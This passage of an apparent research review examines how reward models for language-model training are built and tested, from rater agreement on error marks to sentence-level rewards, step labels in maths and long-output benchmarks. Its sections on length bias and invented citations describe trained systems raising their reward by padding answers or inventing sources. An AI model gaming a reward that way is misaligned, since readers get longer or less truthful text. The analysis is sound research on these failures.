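Agreement was much higher in the fine-grained study, where raters looked for defined errors. On 300 answers that two raters marked, they agreed about relevance errors in 83% of sub-sentences, about factual errors in 92% of sentences and about completeness for 85% of answers. Given how common each type of error was in the data, chance would produce agreement of about 50%, 57% and 63%. This implies kappas of roughly 0.66, 0.82 and 0.60. The kappa for factual errors is the least certain because its data exclude some sentences.

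Raters seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, so Wu and colleagues widened the marks to sub-sentences and sentences. Raters agree more easily when the units are fixed, as they did with clauses in summaries. Wu and colleagues also found that raters agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better, and attributed this to the error types being more concretely defined.

In the rewriting study, all four raters labelled the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark and why. CH-Wang and colleagues do not regard this disagreement as noise. They had not told raters how many passages to mark, so a rater who left a passage unmarked may not have objected to someone else marking it. Two raters could also dislike the same 79-word passage but start their marks at different sentences.

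To test this, researchers would have to show raters each other's marks. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) did so for news translations in *MQM Re-Annotation*. Professional translators marked errors from scratch, then reviewed marks made by themselves, another translator or an automatic system, without knowing which. They could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. The table gives the ranges for English–German and Chinese–English, as percentages of the existing marks.

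| Source of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| Automatic system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

When translators marked errors from scratch, their marks overlapped little, at 0.31 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they saw another translator's marks, they kept or adjusted at least three-quarters of them. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from errors that one translator had missed. Translators also added 30–41% more marks when they reviewed their own marks.

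Translators may have accepted some of these marks out of deference. Riley and colleagues planted false marks on one or two random words, and translators kept or adjusted 18% of them for Chinese–English and 29% for English–German. One translator kept 79% unchanged. If translators accept every valid mark and accept invalid ones at these rates, reviewers considered about 70% of another translator's marks valid. The true share could be lower, since a random false mark is easier to reject than a debatable one.

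Incomplete marking does not fully explain the low overlap either. Overlap between separate groups of translators rose only to 0.36–0.39 after both groups made a second pass. Translators also have a source text and established definitions of an error, whereas the raters in the rewriting study could mark a passage simply because they disagreed with it. Those raters therefore probably had more genuine differences of opinion, as the kappa of 0.47 on their choices also suggests.

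A second pass can reduce omissions and need not take longer. When translators started from an automatic system's marks, they took 2–12% less time than when they started from scratch, and their marks generally agreed better with marks that other translators had already reviewed.

Missed errors do more damage in some training methods than in others. Fine-Grained RLHF treats unmarked sentences as correct, so the reward model learns to reward any errors the rater overlooked. In the translation data, the first translator had found fewer than 60% of the errors that were marked after another translator's review. In stepwise rewriting, an unmarked passage usually appears in both versions of the answer, so the training pair gives no information about whether that passage is good. An error the rater missed is then a lost chance to improve the model, but it doesn't add a false label to the training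 data.

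## Training experiments on whether finer rewards need finer human labels

Developers already have large datasets of human choices between whole outputs, and marking parts of an output takes raters extra time. Several research groups have therefore kept the whole-output labels and trained the reward model to estimate how much each sentence contributed to them. If this works, the model can reward individual sentences without raters having to judge them.

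### Sentence scores from whole-response labels

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, use a segmentation model called SaT to divide each response into sentences, and put a marker after each. They prefer SaT to punctuation rules because a full stop can also be a decimal point or part of computer code.

The reward model reads from left to right and produces a running score at each marker. The score R_i covers the prompt and everything up to the end of sentence i. To isolate the sentence, the researchers take the change in the running score:

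s_i = R_i − R_(i−1)

Here R_0 is the score of the prompt alone. The score of the whole response is a weighted sum of these changes:

response score = w_1 × s_1 + w_2 × s_2 + … + w_n × s_n

The weights come from an attention mechanism. The model computes one list of numbers, q, from the full response and another, k_i, from the text up to the end of sentence i, and multiplies the two lists to get a match score q·k_i. The weight is

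w_i = exp(q·k_i) / (exp(q·k_1) + … + exp(q·k_n))

so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The response scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only a label on the whole response.

For example, a three-sentence response might have running scores of 0 after the prompt and 1.0, 0.4 and 1.4 after each sentence in turn. The sentence scores are the differences between them: 1.0, −0.6 and 1.0. If the match scores are 0, 0.4 and 0.9, the weights are about 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and the response's score is 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.50 = 0.52.

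In reinforcement learning, the system receives these three weighted amounts at the ends of the three sentences. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, each token gets credit for the sum of the rewards still to come, which is 0.52 in the first sentence, 0.32 in the second and 0.50 in the third. The weak second sentence gets the least credit, but the amount is still positive because a good sentence follows it. With a single reward at the end, every token would get 0.52.

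The weights have to be unequal. If every weight were 1, the changes would add up to R_3 − R_0 = 1.4, an ordinary whole-response score. The running scores in between would cancel out, so the label would not constrain them. Qiu and colleagues point this out, and it means the division into sentences depends heavily on the weighting scheme the researchers chose.

### Results against whole-response and token-level models

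The training data were 64,000 prompts, each with two responses, from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Qiu and colleagues describe the labels as human preferences, but the title of the paper that introduced the dataset refers to "scaled AI feedback". The experiment is therefore evidence about what a model can infer from whole-response labels in general, but weaker evidence about human labels.

On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better, the sentence-level model was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the whole-response model, and 7.1 points more accurate on the reasoning questions.

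The researchers then trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare their answers with those of the same models before this training. The table gives the win rates on two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Only the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Reward model | Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval, 3B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
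|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | End | 56.0% | 74.9% | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Token-level | Every token | 55.1% | 74.7% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| Whole-response | Every sentence | 57.9% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 61.4% |
| Sentence-level | End | 60.3% | 74.4% | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| Sentence-level | Every sentence | 60.3% | 76.0% | 71.5% | 63.0% |

Sentence rewards did best or joint best in three of the four columns, but the reason is less clear because the two systems gave different results. On the 8B system, moving the reward from the end of the response to the end of each sentence added 8 points on AlpacaEval with the same reward model. On the 3B system, the same change added nothing, and the whole gain came from the reward model scoring complete responses better. The researchers used one random seed, and with 805 prompts a win rate is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the smaller differences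 are weak evidence.

The third row gives the results of skipping the new training and instead taking differences between an ordinary reward model's running scores. This is close to the equal-weights case. It helped the 8B system a little but made the 3B system's results on Arena-Hard much worse, and answers there became less than half as long. An ordinary reward model is trained only on finished responses, so its score for an unfinished one may reflect little more than that it is incomplete.

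The marker matters too. When Qiu and colleagues trained a version without it, its answers beat the whole-response model's only 52% of the time on AlpacaEval after the correction for length, and a lead that small could easily be chance.

### Segments shorter than a sentence

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, used a smaller unit of reward, a segment of up to about 20 tokens. A new segment starts wherever a language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, on the theory that the first word of a phrase is harder to predict than the rest. The reward model scores each segment in the context of the earlier text, and the plain average of the scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The labels came from a collection of about 700,000 publicly available preferences, including HH-RLHF.

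| Reward model | Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Average answer on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | End | 27.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 characters |
| Sentence-level | Every sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 2,626 characters |
| Token-level | Every token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 1,940 characters |
| Segment-level | Every segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 characters |
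| Whole-response | Every segment | 14.4% | 11.1% | 691 characters |
| Segment-level | End | 27.2% | 30.9% | 2,079 characters |

These figures are for Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and the win rates are against fixed reference models. Segment rewards also beat whole-response and token rewards on two other systems. The last row suggests that the segment model was no better than the ordinary one at scoring complete responses, and that the benefit came from where in the response the rewards were given.

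Yin and colleagues computed sentence rewards differently from Qiu and colleagues, which may explain why Qiu and colleagues saw a general improvement and they did not. Yin and colleagues split text at commas and colons as well as full stops, and averaged the scores without taking differences or learning weights. Qiu and colleagues' own results generally got worse when they used plain averages.

Yin and colleagues also found that the results depended on how they rescaled the rewards before training. They adjusted each segment's score for its position, because scores near the start of a response tend to differ from those near the end. Without any rescaling, the model trained on segment rewards scored 19.6% on AlpacaEval, well below the 27.1% for the model trained on a whole-response reward. A developer who switched to finer rewards without this adjustment could wrongly blame the finer unit for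 the poor result.

### Mathematics, where raters labelled the steps

None of these experiments included human labels for individual sentences. Researchers in mathematical reasoning have collected such labels because a written solution divides naturally into steps, and each step is usually right or wrong.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave raters a school-level word problem, a reference solution and a solution written by a 70-billion-parameter model. The raters marked the model's first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right answer. Steps before the mark counted as correct and later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, the data contained 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

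The researchers compared a process reward model trained on these step labels with an outcome reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right. Each model helped to choose among 96 solutions to every test problem. The final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with step labels and 14.8% without. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.5% contained a reasoning error with step labels and 4.4% without, a difference of about two solutions in the 200 checked for each model. The process model started from the outcome model's parameters, so the comparison measures what step labels add to final-answer labels rather than their effect alone.

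More surprisingly, the outcome model's predictions for single steps matched the raters' step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). In training, a correct step was labelled "incorrect" whenever the solution went wrong later. But similar steps also appeared in successful solutions, and the model apparently learned to score them as correct. This is the best evidence that a reward model can learn local scores from whole-output labels.

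Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because a wrong step in mathematics rarely leads to a right answer. When it does, a label on the final answer rewards the mistake. For example, one system was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplied correctly and got the right answer, 12.

A system rewarded directly for right answers, without a reward model, made reasoning errors in 19.8% of its correct answers, compared with 11.4% for a system that had learned to imitate human solutions. The two systems got a similar share of final answers wrong.

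### A larger collection of step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI using GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. Raters labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and in nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The training set had 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

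The researchers scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90, and lowering one of them to 0.10 reduces the score to 0.09. A single bad step therefore gives the whole solution a low score, which would not happen if the probabilities were added or averaged.

The reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the training data, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers.

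These models had learned from different solutions, however. Raters mostly saw wrong solutions that had fooled an earlier reward model, while the final-answer model learned from a random sample that was about ten times as large. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used their best reward model as the labeller and trained much smaller reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

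- the position of the first wrong step
- one verdict on the whole solution, "correct" only if every step was
- a check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, followed by the verdict on the whole solution. Because both came from the same labeller and the same solutions, most of this gap must come from the information step labels give about where the mistake is. Uesato and colleagues' outcome model had inferred much of this information, but evidently not all.

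The labels would also cost about the same to collect from people. A rater with no final answer to check must look for a mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, and can report where it is once they find it. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly found that marking passages in long answers added little to the time raters spent comparing them.

Lightman and colleagues explain the difference between their result and the earlier one by the amount of data. In their small-scale tests, a few step labels did about as well as many final-answer labels, and step labels did better as both datasets grew.

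### Step labels without raters

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) generates step labels automatically because hiring experts to label steps is expensive. In the usual method, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step. If M of N attempts reach the right answer, the step's label is M / N (*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, 2025). A "hard" label of 1 or 0 is also common. In *SCAN* (2025), a step counts as correct if at least one attempt succeeds.

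This procedure measures whether a model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. Suppose a step is false but the model recovers from it in one attempt out of ten. With eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%, so the false step has a 57% chance of counting as correct. A sound step in a problem that the model can finish only one time in ten has the same chance of counting as correct, so it counts as wrong 43% of the time.

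Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of step labels, including the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. Reward models trained on each source had to find the first error in a solution, or pass the solution if it had none. They were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of their accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. For other problems, the models picked the best of eight solutions.

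| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, earlier public dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Repeated attempts, new dataset | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judgements by a language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human raters | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even with the least data. The comparison is not fully controlled, because people and the automatic methods labelled different solutions. The two automatic methods in the middle rows labelled the same solutions to the same problems, and the judge's labels were the better of the two.

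The models' ranking nearly reversed when they chose among eight solutions, though all four were within 1.6 points of each other and none beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test checks only the final answer, so a reward model loses a point for rejecting a solution that has a false step but a correct answer. Someone who measured only final answers would have concluded that human labels were not worth paying for.

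Zhang and colleagues improved the automatic labels by keeping only the samples for which the repeated attempts and the judge gave the same location for the error. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also notes that the labels change with the model that makes the attempts, and tries to correct the inflated scores that false steps get when that model revises its work. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic step labels can still lag behind human ones, although filtering for agreement helps. The survey also describes PRIME, which needs no step labels and derives step rewards from final-answer labels during training. This is similar to what Qiu and colleagues did with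 preferences, but applied to mathematics. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* also describes estimating step values from the final-answer label alone, and judges this more efficient but less accurate than repeated attempts.

None of these methods transfers easily to a forty-page report, which has no final answer to check. A developer could generate several continuations from page nine and score each completed report with a reward model, but the scores would miss any flaws that raters missed when they labelled whole outputs. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether step labels would work as well in fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut than in mathematics.

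### What dividing a label cannot recover

If raters overlook an error, their choices contain no sign that anything was wrong, however finely a model divides the reward. Their choices can even favour the error. Suppose answers with an invented citation look better researched, and raters who don't check citations prefer them 60% of the time to answers that are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for an answer with the citation is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. A successful sentence-level model would assign that 0.41 to the sentence that contains the invented citation, and reinforcement learning would then encourage the invention more efficiently than it would with a single reward for the whole answer.

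Qiu and colleagues print three answers to a question about odd Christmas traditions that show how easily an error can be missed. Their token-level system's answer included the claim that an English custom involves "adults filling up their own stockings", which the researchers marked as false. The sentence-level system's answer made the same claim in the same words, but they left it unmarked and called that answer the most reliable of the three.

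Even when raters notice an error, the credit assignment problem remains, because many ways of dividing the reward among an output's parts fit the same label, and only regularities across many outputs can distinguish them. These regularities are strong in mathematics, where a false step nearly always makes the answer wrong. They are weaker in open-ended text, where a rater may rightly prefer an output with a false sentence if the rest of it is better. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats a preference between complete outputs as an extension of outcome supervision, in which the learner receives only the total reward. In open-ended text, that total depends on far more than whether each sentence is true, so the effect of one false sentence is harder to isolate.

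The running score can also penalise the wrong sentence when two passages contradict each other. Suppose sentence 2 gives a wrong date and sentence 9 gives the right one. The score can drop only at sentence 9, because nothing contradicted sentence 2 when the model scored it, so the penalty falls on the true sentence. Every earlier sentence shares the loss of credit, but the score does not identify sentence 2 as the source of the error, whereas a rater with the source document could have marked it.

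Both groups support their local scores mainly with a few colour-coded examples and the performance of the trained systems. A more direct check would take little extra work. Wu and colleagues had raters mark false sentences in thousands of answers for Fine-Grained RLHF, so a researcher could test whether the inferred scores drop at those sentences.

### A comparison at equal cost

To find out whether local labels from humans are worth their price, researchers would give the same pairs of outputs to two randomly chosen groups of raters. Both groups would choose the better output in each pair, and one would also mark faults. Each group would work the same number of paid hours. At the speeds CH-Wang and colleagues measured, 100 hours would yield about 860 choices without marks or 790 with them.

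The labels would then train four reward models:

| Human label | Unit of reward | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whole output | The usual baseline |
| Choice | Sentence, inferred | The value of local rewards without local labels |
| Choice made while marking, with the marks discarded | Sentence, inferred | Whether marking makes raters choose more carefully |
| Choice and marks | Sentence, partly labelled | The added value of the marks themselves |

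Each reward model would train the same system, with equal effort spent on tuning. New raters with access to sources would then compare whole outputs and count errors both within and across passages.

No published experiment appears to have used human labels to separate the benefit of local rewards from the benefit of local labels. Lightman and colleagues came closest in design, since they varied only the label, but their labeller was a model and their problems were mathematical. Wu and colleagues used human labels that took roughly equal rater time, but they did not try to infer sentence rewards from the whole-output preferences, so their result could reflect either benefit.

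## Tests of existing preference data and reward models on long outputs

Many existing reward models were trained on comparisons of whole answers, often only a few hundred words long. If such labels are too coarse for long text, these models should often choose wrongly between long outputs. To test this, researchers need sets of long outputs in which one is clearly better, and someone has to identify it.

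### Who decided which output was better

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains about 1,580 such sets across five kinds of task. The paper gives a total of 1,816, but its five categories add up to the lower figure. More than 15 language models wrote the responses, and the researchers dropped any response shorter than 200 tokens.

| Category | Average length of better responses | Average length of worse responses | Difference |
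|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 1,463 tokens | 1,013 tokens | 44% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | 55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% |
| Mathematics | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% |

The better responses average 3,208 tokens overall, or about 2,400 words, since a token is about three-quarters of an English word. The mathematical solutions raise that average. In the other four categories, the better responses average about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words. Most of these outputs are therefore closer in length to an essay than to a forty-page report.

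For mathematics, the researchers checked the final answers automatically and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. For the other categories, GPT-4o wrote a list of weighted criteria for each request and scored every response against them. The researchers picked one response at random as the better one, along with three that had scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the better response with each of the other three, and the researchers kept the set only if the better response clearly beat them all.

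Huang and colleagues do not report having people check these labels. The labels therefore reflect what two language models agreed on, and a response would not be marked down for an error that both models missed. The labels may also depend on how the models are asked to judge the responses. When a version of GPT-4o was asked to pick the best of the four responses, it chose the one labelled best only 47% to 60% of the time, although GPT-4o's scores had helped produce the labels.

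A human check would take time but would be feasible. The four responses in an average writing set contain about 6,800 words, which take 27 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Three people who each read 100 such sets would need about 136 hours combined.

### Scores on long outputs

Outside mathematics, a reward model gets a set right only if it ranks the best response above the three others, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Mathematics sets have only one other response, so guessing succeeds 50% of the time. Huang and colleagues tested ordinary reward models, which they call classifiers, and generative models, language models that write out their verdict. The table shows six of the 22 models they list.

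| Model | Kind | Overall | RewardBench 2 | Mathematics | Questions | Retrieved documents | Chat | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (3B) | Classifier | 74.9% | 74.9% | 78.7% | 87.5% | 57.3% | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6% | 72.3% | 78.4% | 58.0% | 70.6% | 80.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.4% | 76.5% | 80.1% | 57.1% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 79.4% |
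| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 74.4% | 76.1% | 72.3% | 59.7% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6% | 77.2% | 90.2% | 58.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 60.9% | 64.9% | 73.1% | 46.5% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.9% |

The first row looks odd. Only that model and one other Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored above 61.1% on questions. The row's category scores also average about 75.5% when weighted by category size, but the reported total is 74.9%. The other models' totals in the table match their category scores. The ranking at the top is therefore not reliable. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

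Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models are much worse at judging long text than text in general, but their figures give this little support. Several of the classifiers score above 90% on the original RewardBench, where each question has only two options. A model that wins each comparison 90% of the time, independently, would beat three alternatives only 73% of the time. The drop from about 90% to about 70% on long text could therefore come from the larger number of options.

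RewardBench 2 is a fairer comparison, because most of its questions also have four options. The 22 models averaged only 1.5 percentage points lower on long outputs, and seven scored higher. The two tests contain different tasks, so the similar scores don't prove that length is harmless. The list also includes only the models that did best on long outputs, which makes the gap look smaller.

The paper also claims that generative models do better on mathematics because they can reason through a solution before judging it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90%, but the other generative models scored 70% to 80%, which overlaps with the classifiers' range of 65% to 79%.

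Generative models usually did worse when they scored each response separately. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 60.9% to 41.1%, largely because it often gave several responses the same score and the researchers counted ties as wrong. Coarse scores can therefore understate a judge's ability.

### Where the error is

To separate the effects of length and position, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two copies of each response, then inserted a false statement or harmful content into one and something similar but true or harmless at the same point in the other.

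The researchers made one insertion per 1,000 tokens. Each pair probably contained only one error, rather than up to eight in the longest responses, because 100 requests, two kinds of error and 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 insertions per request give exactly the 7,200 pairs they report.

Nothing else in the text can outweigh the error, as it could in an ordinary comparison of two outputs, so a perfect judge would be right every time, however long the text is.

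GPT-4o became less accurate as responses got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. The classifier, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, was less affected by length but was more accurate when the error was near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the two texts in each of its training pairs begin with the same request and differ only later. Reward models also usually produce their score at the last token, which may give nearby text more influence.

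If a developer trained a system with such a classifier, a false statement on the first page would tend to lower the reward less than the same statement on the last page. Reinforcement learning would then do less to correct the opening of a report, even if human raters had read it carefully.

The researchers tested only one model of each kind this way. Each planted error was a single false statement or piece of harmful content, so the test doesn't show whether a reward model would detect a contradiction between two distant passages.

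### Length as a shortcut

The better responses were 33% to 55% longer on average in the categories that language models labelled, but only 5% longer in mathematics, where the label depended on the final answer. Huang and colleagues point out that this need not be bias, because a longer response often contains more useful detail. But a reward model could still do well on this test partly by favouring length. The paper doesn't report the score of a model that always picks the longest response, which would show how well length alone predicts the labels.

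A reward model can easily learn about length from whole-output labels because almost every pair provides some evidence about it, while a particular kind of false claim may appear in one pair in a hundred. If longer answers win because they cover more, the label doesn't separate the extra coverage from the extra words, so the reward model may learn to reward both. A system trained with that reward model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

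*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour padding by changing one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o took an answer to each of 100 questions, rewrote it to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

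Three people judged each pair and could call a tie. Paid online participants judged every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Across the five features, four reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The reward models scored the longer, padded version higher 60.1% of the time, while the human majority preferred it 33.7% of the time.

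However, people agreed less about length than about any other feature. Their agreement was 71.9% on a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random between two options would score 75% on average. Raters could also choose a tie, which lowers the score expected by chance somewhat, but their agreement on individual pairs was still close to chance.

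The general preference for shorter answers is better established. People preferred the longer answer in 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, and chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. But agreement on particular pairs was so low that some of the conflicts over length must come from noise in the human votes.

A follow-up experiment fits this explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models 1,000 extra training pairs in which the rejected answer was padded. The models then chose the longer version 15 percentage points less often, but they disagreed with the human majority only 3.4 points less often, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.

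All the questions about length were single sentences, so the result may not hold for long reports, where readers often want detail. It still shows why a benchmark needs some sets in which the shorter output is better. Two of the four reward models also appear in *Long-form RewardBench*, where they scored about 70% and 68%, and a preference for length could have raised those scores.

Smaller units of reward don't remove the problem on their own, since Fine-Grained RLHF also needed its relevance model to keep answers from growing.

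### What a long input adds

Judging a long output is a different task from judging an answer about a long input. A two-sentence answer about a 300-page contract takes seconds to read, but the judge has to find the right clause to check it. With a 300-page output, the judge has to check that the text is consistent with itself as well as with any source.

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced the similarly named Long-RewardBench, which tests long inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Its labels come from automatic measures, such as overlap with a reference answer, and no human raters took part. To produce worse answers, the researchers cut parts of the source, added irrelevant text or used weaker models.

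Tang and colleagues' results across all the tasks are mixed. As inputs grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 58% to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 61% to 81% for Qwen2.5-72B, but fell from 75% to 37% for Llama-3.3-70B. Tang and colleagues also write that strong reward models fall below 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, once the input exceeds 4,000 tokens, but that claim comes from four generative models on two tasks.

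Another model, Gemma-2-27B, scored 0% at every length tested from 16,000 tokens up. The researchers attribute scores below chance to verdicts in the wrong format, which count as errors. Bad judgement can't easily explain a score of 0%, since choosing at random between two answers would be right half the time.

*OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also describes its subject as long-context generation, but many of the outputs are short. The tasks were to answer questions in a few sentences using web pages, describe restaurants from structured data and summarise news articles. OpenAI's o3 model compared two responses on invented content, completeness, wordiness and, for the questions, citation of sources. The label was the majority of three judgements by o3.

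The researchers checked these labels by having three annotators who had studied journalism judge 100 pairs from each task. The annotators' majority matched o3's label 81% of the time (77% for questions, 83% for restaurants and 82% for news). The best existing reward model matched o3's labels on 78.1% of the test pairs, and a new one trained on 33,000 of o3's labels matched on 85.9%.

The new reward model therefore agreed with o3 more often than people did. If the models' disagreements with o3 were unrelated to the annotators', the new model would match the human majority only about 72% of the time, and the existing model about 67%. The improvement could be smaller when measured against human judgments than it was on the test, because part of what the new model learned may be specific to o3.

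### Checking sentences and whole answers together

An earlier study compared reward methods directly with human preferences. For answers about long documents, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LongReward*, had a language model give four scores from 0 to 10 and averaged them. The scores used different units and different amounts of context:

- For **faithfulness**, the model divided the answer into factual statements of about a sentence each and checked each one against the five most relevant passages of the source.
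- For **completeness**, it collected relevant information from every part of the source, then judged whether the whole answer covered it.
- For **logic**, it read the whole answer and looked for contradictions and errors in reasoning, without the source.
- For **helpfulness**, it judged the whole answer against the question.

The researchers compared the results with 464 pairs that people had labelled. The source documents averaged about 35,600 words, counting characters instead of words for those in Chinese.

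| Method | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Reward model that saw only the question and answer | 58.3% |
| Language model that compared both answers directly, with the source | 57.1% |
| All four scores | 66.2% |
| Without helpfulness | 63.1% |
| Without logic | 62.3% |
| Without faithfulness | 57.8% |
| Without completeness | 57.8% |

Access to the source did not help the model that compared two answers directly, but it did help when the method first split the judgment into smaller checks. Checking sentences was not enough, because leaving out completeness hurt results as much as leaving out faithfulness.

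The 464 pairs came from only 50 questions, so they are less informative than 464 unrelated pairs would be. But they are more practical for humans to label, because a rater who has read one long source can judge about nine pairs on it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences derived from these scores. The average number of facts in its answers rose from 21.8 to 32.9, and the share supported by the source rose from 91.9% to 92.9%, according to an automatic check. These figures imply that the number of unsupported facts per answer also rose, from about 1.8 to 2.3. A faithfulness score based on the share of supported statements would therefore improve, even though the longer answers may be worse for a reader who needs every statement to be true.

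### Why a reward model might fail

If a reward model overlooks false statements planted on the first page, a developer can reject it without knowing why it missed them. To fix the model, the developer needs to know the cause. The training labels may have been too coarse, the training examples may have been too short, or the model may be unable to process long text well enough.

Some evidence suggests that training on longer text helps generative reward models more than classifiers. Huang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of responses, from short to long, and tested them on long outputs. Classifiers did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, while generative models tended to do better after training on longer responses. Tang and colleagues found a similar contrast with long inputs. Their training raised the accuracy of the generative model Qwen3-8B, averaged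 across input lengths, from 38% to 62%, but improved two classifiers by only about two points. Some of Qwen3-8B's gain probably came from learning to give its verdict in the right format.

Model size also seems to matter. Two of the classifiers in *Long-form RewardBench* come in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger versions scored 2.9 and 7.4 points higher on long outputs, and 3.3 and 4.0 points higher on RewardBench 2.

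None of these tests kept the outputs the same and changed only how finely people labelled them, so they provide no direct evidence about the effect of coarse labels. Even the classifier's weakness on early errors fits all three explanations. A whole-output label doesn't mark where the error was, the training pairs may rarely have differed near the beginning, and the model may lose information from early text before it produces a score.

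The planted-error pairs could help separate these causes. A researcher could train two copies of a classifier on long pairs with errors at every position, one using only the choice between the two outputs and the other with the errors marked. If both copies then detected early errors, the original training examples were probably the cause. If only the copy trained with marked errors did, coarse labels would be the more likely cause. If neither did, a larger or different model might be needed.
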